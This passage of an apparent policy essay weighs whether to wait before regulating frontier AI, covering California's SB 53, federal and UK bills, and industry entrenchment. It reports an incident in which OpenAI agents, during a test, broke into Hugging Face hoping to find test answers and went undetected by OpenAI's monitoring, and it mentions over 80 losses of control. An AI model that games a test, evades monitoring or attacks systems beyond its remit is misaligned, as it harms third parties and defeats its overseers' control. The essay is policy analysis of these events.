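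The recommendations most closely tied to the incident might not have stopped it. The state can order a shutdown only if it knows something is wrong. The attack was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so a report due within 48 hours of that discovery would have come after the damage was done. Independent testing is more likely to have helped, if the testers had examined the test environment as well as the models. The shutdown power would be more useful against a problem that lasts for weeks, such as a model that keeps attacking other systems while its developer argues that the risk is acceptable.

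A shutdown order does well by Collingridge's criteria because officials can lift it as soon as they find they were wrong. A cap on recursive self-improvement would be harder to design. Officials would have to decide where ordinary help with programming ends and automated research begins, and change the cap as methods change. They would also rely on companies for most of their information. Requiring companies to disclose how much computing power they use for automated research is a sensible first step, because it would show officials what is happening before they choose a limit. But the cap will come too late to matter if developers automate their research faster than the state learns to measure it.

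### Ball's three conditions after the incidents

In 2024, Dean Ball argued for waiting to regulate because he doubted that three conditions would occur together: a sudden leap in harmful ability, uncontrolled models, and policymakers who stayed indifferent for 6 to 18 months. California's experience since July 2026 gives some evidence on each.

**Harm.** The evidence so far favors Ball on this condition. The agents damaged another company without causing a catastrophe, so policymakers received the kind of warning he expected. But he also observed that the damage from a cyberattack depends on the target. Several hundred agents attacked a platform for AI developers because they thought it held the answers to a test. If they had thought the answers were on a hospital's network, they might have done much more harm with the same skills. The incident therefore doesn't show that a warning will always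 come before a catastrophe.

Ball's argument has fared worst on control. He thought a developer that keeps its weights private was unlikely to control a model badly, because it can monitor its customers. But the July 2026 attack happened during OpenAI's own test, with no customer involved, and OpenAI's monitoring of the test did not alert it to the attack. More than 80 losses of control suggest that this was not a freak accident, though some may have been minor.

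Ball was right that governments would not ignore the evidence. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its disclosure, and California's legislators held a hearing within three weeks. California sued OpenAI and published its recommendations within four months.

Despite the attention, a Californian bill that passes in 2027 would normally not apply until January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI's disclosure. That is almost all of Ball's 18-month window. Legislators may well vote to make it effective sooner. Until it takes effect, a developer whose agents broke into another company in the same way and did similar damage would still have no clear duty under SB 53 to report it.

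Ball also worried that a government that felt threatened would lash out. The state's response was more orderly, since officials consulted experts for two months and then published proposals that legislators can debate. However, the proposals would give the state more power to order a shutdown or restrict research than SB 1047 would have. If legislators pass them in full, developers' defeat of SB 1047 will have led to a stricter law.

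#### Updating the estimate

The earlier calculation gave a leap in harmful ability a probability of 0.5, an uncontrolled model 0.34, and a failure by governments to respond in time 0.4, for a combined probability of about 7%. All of these numbers were invented, but one can still see how the evidence would change them. Suppose that someone raises the chance of an uncontrolled model to 0.9 and leaves the rest alone:

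0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18

That person might also decide that the early warning makes a sudden leap less likely, at 0.3, and that the quick political reaction halves the chance of a failure to respond, to 0.2:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.05

So someone could take all this evidence seriously and end up slightly less worried. The result now depends mostly on the first and last numbers. Both could rise again if legislators don't turn the recommendations into law, or if the next incident is far more damaging than the last.

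### What SB 53 contributed

Most of the response would probably have happened without SB 53. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, and OpenAI then disclosed its part in it, though SB 53 did not require it to. The 15-state coalition relied on general laws, and the front page of Bonta's complaint cites only general laws. Bonta also had influence over OpenAI through an agreement he signed as part of its 2025 restructuring, which committed the company to certain security measures, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico.

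SB 53 was meant to produce evidence, but the complaint's most striking figure, the 80 losses of control, came from what OpenAI told the Attorney General's office. The law may have produced useful information in private, through the summaries of internal-use risk that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. Nobody outside the government knows whether OpenAI's summaries contained any hint of what happened in July.

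Still, SB 53 gave the state modest advantages in responding, of the kind that supporters of a foothold expect. Because California had a reporting law, legislators could ask an official why it had not applied, and he identified a specific gap. OpenAI framed its request as an amendment to SB 53. Several of the November recommendations would also change SB 53's existing rules, for example by shortening the deadline and widening protection for whistleblowers. The state already has an office to receive the additional reports.

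There is also some evidence that SB 53 held back stronger rules. In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, Wiener told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, though he did not consider the work finished. In early September, Newsom's office cited SB 53 in answer to critics who wanted more. But Newsom issued his executive order less than two weeks later, so having a weak law did not delay him for long after a serious incident. It is harder to know whether California would have passed stronger rules before July 2026 without SB 53. Newsom had already vetoed one attempt, and nothing in the public record suggests that he would have signed a similar bill in 2025.

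## The United States Congress and the United Kingdom: governments that waited

While California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models, members of Congress spent much of 2025 arguing over whether to stop the states. In 2026 they wrote several bills, but by 5 December Congress had enacted none. Britain promised a frontier AI law in 2024 and then kept putting it off. We can use both cases to test the advice to wait for better evidence, because some of that evidence has now arrived.

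### The attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Ordinary preemption replaces state laws with a federal statute, whereas a moratorium suspends the states' authority for a time and need not replace their laws with anything (Center for American Progress, 2025).

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the proposal would have restricted states from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, while sparing laws that made AI easier to adopt. Its supporters offered to shorten it from ten years to five, but the compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Ten years is a long time in AI. A similar bar passed in July 2015 would have begun before OpenAI existed and expired more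 than two years after the release of ChatGPT.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice" (Whitford, 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). In December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* points out that neither attempt came with a meaningful federal standard.

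President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws, and asked officials to draft a national framework for Congress to pass. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued that the order defied voters in Republican and Democratic states alike.

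A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and the order did not stop states from legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following year. The order may have discouraged some other states from legislating, but it is hard to count bills that were never written.

### How preemption changes the case for waiting

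Waiting to regulate has option value only if somebody can act on what they learn. A moratorium on state AI laws without a federal standard forces states to wait, and it makes waiting riskier because only Congress can then act. Anton Leicht opposed the moratorium for this reason in July 2025, although he thought it was too early for comprehensive regulation.

The two-period example from earlier can show the size of the effect. There, waiting cost 4.4 − 3.8q, where q was the chance of passing an effective law once the danger proved real, and one version set q at 0.4. Suppose that this 0.4 comes from two independent sources, a 0.25 chance that Congress acts in time and a 0.2 chance that the states do:

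1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4

A bar on state laws reduces q to 0.25. The same reasoning applies if Congress passes the strict but imperfect rule from the example in period one. Let c be the chance that legislators strengthen this rule once the danger proves real. Its expected cost is then:

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 10 × (1 − c)) = 3.8 − 2c

If only Congress can strengthen the rule, c is 0.25. If the federal rule is a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules, the states can strengthen it too, and c is 0.4.

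| | States may act | States may not act |
|---|---|---|
| No federal rule in period one | 4.4 − 3.8 × 0.4 = 2.88 | 4.4 − 3.8 × 0.25 = 3.45 |
| Federal rule in period one | 3.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 3.00 | 3.8 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.30 |

Barring state laws without passing a federal one has the highest cost of the four choices. If there is a federal rule, barring stricter state rules costs only 0.30 more than allowing them. These figures leave out the cost of complying with several state laws. If that cost averaged more than 0.30, a single national rule would cost less than a federal minimum that states could exceed, though it would be harder to correct.

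The chances are also unlikely to be independent. The same lobbying could defeat a bill in Washington and in Sacramento, which would make the states a less useful second chance than assumed in the table. But a strict state law might push Congress to act.

#### The case for one national rule

A national rule suits frontier models better than it suits most products. A company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a state that regulates training in effect regulates it for the whole country. People in Ohio use the same models as Californians but have no vote for the California legislature. The federal government also knows far more than the states about biological weapons and foreign hackers, and it negotiates with other countries. Anthropic, which wanted state laws as a backstop, still called federal legislation the ideal because it would be uniform and could draw on this expertise.

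The Carnegie Endowment studied when Congress had preempted state law for earlier technologies and found that differences between state laws had not usually been enough to justify preemption. The industry also had to form a national market, in which economies of scale outweighed the benefits of local choice. Carnegie placed the "sweet spot" for preemption after conflicting laws had begun to multiply but before state regulation was deeply entrenched. This resembles Croy's middle period, when people know something about a technology and can still change it.

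By that test, Congress has a reasonable case for acting soon, because the market for frontier models is national and three states have laws regulating them. But New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording, so the laws hardly conflict and a single rule would still save little. It would save more if California adopted its experts' proposals for state-set safety standards and other states chose different standards.

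The Center for American Progress offers the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a federal baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. The act gives states less freedom over new cars. California can request a waiver to set stricter exhaust standards, and other states can copy California's standards but cannot write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. A similar arrangement for AI would keep most of the benefit of uniformity and let a second legislature correct a mistake. However, the waivers depend on political support, and Congress and President Trump revoked several of them in 2025.

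### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress put forward at least four substantial proposals for frontier models between June and November 2026:

| Proposal | Stage it reached | Main rules | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Discussion draft | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months | Bars laws on developing AI models for three years |
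| FRONTIER Act, July | Introduced in the House | Similar, with emergency powers | Displaces state rules on catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft, September | Unpublished | Duty of care, federal power to block a release | Overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act, November | Published outline | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency powers | Lets states adopt stronger rules |

#### The June draft

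Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. It used the same compute threshold as the state laws and included most of their duties. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as one of the first bipartisan attempts in Congress to deal with both frontier safety and preemption.

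The draft was stricter than the state laws. Large developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The auditor would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, whereas Illinois's audits mainly check whether a company followed its own commitments. The government could order extra audits after an incident, and developers could be fined up to $1 million for each day a violation continued.

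The federal draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike most of California's, did not require anyone to be harmed. The draft would therefore probably have required a report of an escape like the one that ended at Hugging Face six weeks later. But it left out California's deception clause, so if it had replaced the state laws, a model tricking its developer without escaping might no longer have counted as an incident.

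The draft's preemption clause drew the strongest objections. It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, though not their use. Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the minimum now set by state laws into "a federal ceiling" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

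A three-year limit is much easier to correct than a ten-year one, and in this case the federal rules would have filled the gap. But AI laws can go out of date in much less than three years. SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when the Hugging Face incident showed that its definition was too narrow. The line between development and use is also unclear, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. A state law on chatbots might require a company to change how it trains a model, and courts would have to decide whether that law remained valid.

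#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan revised the frontier part of the draft for seven weeks. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, the same week that OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, cited the escape as a reason for the bill in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

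The sponsors narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks that the bill addressed and left state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection in place. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft. But the three state frontier AI laws cover catastrophic risk, so the bill would still have preempted them.

The bill also tied its coverage to how much a company spends on AI research and development, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had recommended in 2025. This test would cover an efficient developer whose models stay below 10^26 operations. If it works as intended, the bill addressed this weakness before California's officials have to advise on it in January 2027.

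Many safety advocates praised the bill. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but adds that passing such a law still looks like "a pretty heavy lift". Leicht thought the bill was worth pursuing because outside evaluation would give the government insight into models that companies use internally. A press office naturally selects favourable quotations, but several in this collection also list faults.

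One fault is that California's reporting rule could lapse on the day the federal law passed, months before the new federal office could receive a report. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits, so wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The EU made a similar timing mistake when it set a date for its high-risk rules before it had the standards to apply them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a route for whistleblowers.

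#### The Senate draft

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

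John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was running the talks with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In 2025, Cruz had pushed for preemption without a meaningful federal standard. Now he was discussing a federal power that was in some respects stronger than anything in SB 1047. That bill would have banned unreasonably risky releases but left the state to enforce the ban in court. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and they had published no text.

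That month, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that the process might not be quick. Congress passed no AI safeguards before the November midterms.

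#### The proposals of 19 November

House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine companies for violations, and give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office. Maloy wanted to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. On the same day, Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would also let states keep stronger laws.

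In eighteen months, the leading House proposals went from a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, with no federal standard, to federal standards that states could exceed. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so the details could change again.

### What January may change

Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and take control on 3 January 2027. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined fears about dangerous models with complaints about electricity bills, so the result is weak evidence of how much support any particular safety rule has.

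Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress begins, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. A bar on stricter state laws now looks less likely, because Trahan, the Democrat who helped write the 2026 versions, has moved towards a federal minimum that states can exceed. But Republicans may still demand a bar in exchange for their votes. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they would need at least four Republicans. President Trump could still veto the bill.

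In that letter, John Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan the next leader could begin on the first day. He also suggested a special committee on AI and said the Senate should consider banning recursive self-improvement. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, one of the two candidates, replied by proposing mandatory independent evaluation and legal liability for developers.

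Van Hollen lost to Chuck Schumer, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Schumer had led the Senate's work on AI before, in 2023, when he held a series of meetings between senators, company leaders and researchers. Hickok and Rotenberg think he made a serious mistake by holding much of that work behind closed doors. The work did not lead to a law on frontier models.

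The new majorities can get results sooner by investigating than by legislating. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that they will gain the power to issue subpoenas. A committee does not need 60 votes or the president's signature to demand records of how often a company has lost control of its models. Those records would address the part of the information problem caused by secrecy, without committing Congress to a rule. However, a hearing cannot make a company change its tests, and committees already have many other targets, including the chipmaker Nvidia.

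### Britain's postponed bill

Britain began with an explicit policy of waiting. In October 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government would not rush to regulate and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Instead he set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and studies their risks.

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that took a different approach, proposing binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month repeated the aim in weaker terms. Ministers expected to consult on a bill by the end of 2024, but they postponed it, partly to see what the Trump administration would do. In mid-2025 they planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, but put it off until at least 2026. Britain still appears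 to have no statute on frontier models.

The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has meanwhile built the expertise that such a law would need. Developers have let it test models before release. In 2024, Anthropic cited the institute's conclusion that models could supply expert-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, and that some answered science questions roughly as well as people with doctorates. This is the kind of preparation Winter and Bullock recommend, and it began before most other governments had anyone who could do the work.

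But the institute relies on developers' consent, because it has no statutory power to demand a model, require a report or delay a release. Like the US Surgeon General in the leaded petrol case, it lacks the authority to act, though unlike the Surgeon General it has the money to investigate. If its testers found a serious danger and the developer disagreed, ministers would have to persuade the developer or ask Parliament for a new law.

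Waiting is probably less risky for Britain than for the United States. A government with a large majority in the House of Commons can pass an urgent bill in weeks, so it is more likely than Congress to act once it has the evidence. However, most frontier developers train their models in America, so a British law could do more about what they sell in Britain than about a model escaping during testing in California.

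### Anthropic's eighteen months

On 31 October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic wrote in *The case for targeted regulation* that "governments should urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months" because the time left to prevent risks in advance was quickly running out. It warned that delay could lead to badly designed, knee-jerk rules that hampered progress without preventing disasters.

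Anthropic asked for a law that would require companies to publish their safety policies and test results and make it possible to verify them. It also wanted the law to give companies a reason to adopt good precautions, since a company required only to be transparent "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". Finally, it wanted the rules to be simple and narrowly focused.

The eighteen months ended on 30 April 2026. By then, only a few relevant laws were on the books:

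- **California** had SB 53, which had applied since January.
- **New York** had passed and amended the RAISE Act, which would not take effect until January 2027.
- **The European Union** had duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.
- **Congress and the British Parliament** had passed nothing comparable.

The two state laws met most of Anthropic's first request, though not the part about verification, and arguably met the third. They did little to meet the second, because they let companies choose their own precautions. The EU's law went further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks. Anthropic had called federal law its first choice and state law a backstop, but at the deadline the United States had only the state laws.

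The deadline could not be proved right or wrong because Anthropic did not specify what would become impossible afterwards. Governments could still act, as Illinois did when it passed its law in July 2026. But Anthropic had also recalled its warning, from about a year earlier, that models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and weapons within two to three years. The cybersecurity warning held up well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than three months after the eighteen months ran out, so governments had missed the chance to require precautions before the first serious incidents.

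In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later explained the company's approach by citing the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was clear that AI might become dangerous but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, expecting the evidence they produced to help legislators design targeted rules later. Amodei thinks it is now time for those rules. He wants outside testing for every model above a compute threshold, and a government power to block a release, modelled on aviation safety.

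Amodei's account slightly simplifies the record, since Anthropic was already asking for more than transparency in October 2024. He cites the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic discovered in its own work, so the evidence that changed his mind did not come mainly from transparency laws. The company has an obvious interest in which rules governments choose, but here it is asking for stricter rules on its own products. Amodei also worries that the policies now under discussion are at least a year behind the technology, which suggests that waiting for clearer evidence used up much of the time available to act on it.

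### Did evidence of danger move the federal government?

In 2024, Dean Ball predicted that clearer evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe would probably prompt the federal government to act, and he gave this as a reason for California to wait. Some parts of this prediction have held up better than others.

**Attention.** Ball was right about attention. In 2025 Congress mainly debated whether to stop the states from regulating AI. By September 2026 Republican leaders in the Senate were discussing a power to block dangerous models, and sponsors of both House bills cited the summer's incidents. But the change had begun before the Hugging Face attack. In June, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

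So far, Congress has not acted as Ball predicted. By 5 December 2026, 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure, no federal statute required a frontier developer to test a model, report an escape or submit to an audit. The reviews the president ordered are voluntary. On 20 November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set rules in the next Congress, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Ball allowed 6 to 18 months, which for this incident runs until January 2028, so Congress could still prove him right.

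He might also object that the July attack was not the evidence he had in mind, because it did limited damage and he was writing about the potential for catastrophe. But if an attack of this size is too small to produce a federal law, California was being asked to wait for a considerably worse one.

The evidence on quality favours Ball. The House bills are better designed than SB 1047 in some respects, particularly their licensed auditors and a coverage test based on research spending. Legislators who had waited could learn from the weaknesses of earlier laws, but only because some states had already legislated. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft closely followed the framework in the California, New York and Illinois laws, including their definitions, published safety plans and incident reports. If every state had followed Ball's advice, Congress would have had the same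 evidence of danger in the summer of 2026 but not nearly as much tested legal text to work from.

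## How hard frontier AI has become to control

Congress and the British government can still pass the laws they postponed. The power problem is whether those laws would work once so many people, companies and lenders depend on AI. Several measurements since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 show how far this dependence has grown. It is a bigger obstacle to some laws than to others. A requirement to test models before release would hardly affect existing users, whereas a halt to training more capable models would disrupt the plans of almost everyone who has invested in them.

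### How many people use it

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to keynote figures Willison recorded in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion users across all of the company's products, so this figure may overstate ChatGPT's own growth.

These counts give equal weight to someone who asks for one recipe a week and a programmer who works with a model all day. OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users, so about one user in eighteen was paying.

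Business use is probably a better sign of entrenchment. If OpenAI had to withdraw a model, the companies that built on it would have to test their software with another one and perhaps rewrite it. Other companies' software passed 200 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute through OpenAI's models in 2023 and more than 15 billion a minute by early 2026, a 75-fold increase. But newer models often use many more tokens on each task, so dependence has probably grown much less than that.

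People can depend on AI without depending on one company. CTV News reports that OpenAI had expected to reach a billion users sooner but faced more competition. Users who can switch to a rival can cope if a regulator withdraws one company's model. This makes a single developer easier to restrain, but it does not make the technology easier to restrain, because the rival usually sells the same kind of system.

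### Money already promised

Anthropic had about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). An amended filing a week later raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. At that rate, it would bring in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in those twelve months.

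A company in this position could not easily afford a long halt. If a law stopped all of Anthropic's work for a month, the company would still owe an average of about $5.9 billion ($70.7 billion / 12), with no sales to cover it. A law that delayed one new model by a month would cost far less, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and use the computers to run them.

Anthropic's reported total of $895.4 billion in commitments is only a rough guide to how tightly the company is bound. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion, almost a quarter, depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. But the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic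 could also use much of this computing power for safety research or a different kind of model, so the contracts commit it more to a scale of spending than to a technical approach.

Lenders also have a stake in AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that companies are financing AI in "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" ways, which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that spends the money on its chips. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the largest technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. It puts those firms' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

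The Bank says these commitments could come under strain if investors lower their expectations of AI revenue. A strict law might lower those expectations, which would give even a finance ministry with no opinion on model testing a reason to oppose it. This may be the most serious sign of entrenchment so far, because it gives people who neither make nor use AI an interest in protecting its revenue.

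However, the Bank was warning about borrowing and did not discuss what safety laws would cost. Its $4 trillion figure also appears to include debts from these firms' other businesses. Investors can also lose confidence without new legislation. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq composite share index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, and prices then partly recovered. The Bank found no significant effect on broader markets, but this was only a partial test because defaults on loans would probably do more damage than a fall in share prices.

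### Spending on elections

Collingridge expected an entrenched industry to defend itself politically, and AI companies and investors did so in the 2026 elections. They worked mainly through super PACs, American groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

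But the industry was divided. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The table uses figures from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, whose estimates for South Carolina differ:

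| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
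| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's defeat may therefore be less of a success for Leading the Future than it looks. Bores also thought the group's money had drawn more attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

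These results suggest that the industry can't just buy the Congress it wants, though the election was a poor test. Democrats did well across the country, so many Republicans would have lost no matter how much AI groups spent. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, where a donor can win a future legislator's goodwill without affecting the result. Its campaign against Bores may also discourage other state legislators from writing AI laws, an effect that election results would not show.

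### Voters and industries that want rules

A growing technology also attracts opposition, which is a good reason to doubt that entrenchment always favours the industry. On the day of the midterms, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Their concerns included electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction, according to Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026). In Texas, the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could restrict them, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

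Votes to restrict data centres can slow entrenchment directly, because a data centre that a county refuses never gains employees or lenders who would lose if it closed. But a developer can build in another county, or answer complaints about electricity bills by paying for its own power supply, and then train whatever model it likes. Voters who restrict data centres may not have decided anything about how companies should test their models.

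Some industries have a more direct interest in safety. The Bank of England repeated its warning that frontier models threaten the cybersecurity of financial firms, so banks have a reason to support rules on models that can hack. Anthropic's backing for Public First shows that even a leading developer may want more regulation, although a large company may also gain from rules that smaller rivals find harder to follow.

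The counter-argument is strongest for harms that users and neighbours experience directly, such as fraud, unreliable answers and higher bills, because when AI is widely used, many people notice these harms and complain. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, because daily chatbot users are in no more danger from an engineered virus than non-users are, and they would lose more from a strict law.

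### What developers can and cannot take back

Dependence makes a change harder, but some steps cannot be reversed at all. The clearest example is publishing a model's weights. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral previewed the model on 6 October 2026 and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities before publishing the weights. By 29 October anybody could download them from Hugging Face. A compressed version runs on four Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), so a user does not need a data centre.

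Mistral kept training the model during those three weeks, and its score on a test of coding by AI agents rose from 28% to 41%. The published model was therefore considerably more capable than the preview, and outsiders probably had less time to test it. If they find a serious danger now, Mistral can correct only later versions.

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. But the Bank of England warns that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to disable or remove, so this figure may not hold for altered copies.

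Open weights do reduce another kind of dependence, which is dependence on the developer. A hospital that runs its own copy of Large 4 can keep using it if Mistral raises its prices or closes. Large 4 was also some way behind the frontier. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, judges preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's 78% of the time.

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can withdraw it within a day. Anthropic has already withdrawn two models because of US export controls. Customers have to find a replacement when a model is withdrawn, but the developer can restore access if the decision proves mistaken. If someone steals the weights, the developer can no longer fully withdraw the model.

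Data centres and debts lie between these extremes. The owner of a data centre can use it for other computing or sell it, though perhaps at a loss. Borrowers can renegotiate a debt, or lenders can write it off, but this takes time and somebody bears the cost. Large data centres are also easier to regulate than a downloaded file, because they stay in one place and use so much electricity that officials can find them.

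### Three decisions to stop

In November 2026 three driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo entered a closed construction zone on a Californian freeway, and another appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The company then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the Californian order did not cover (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

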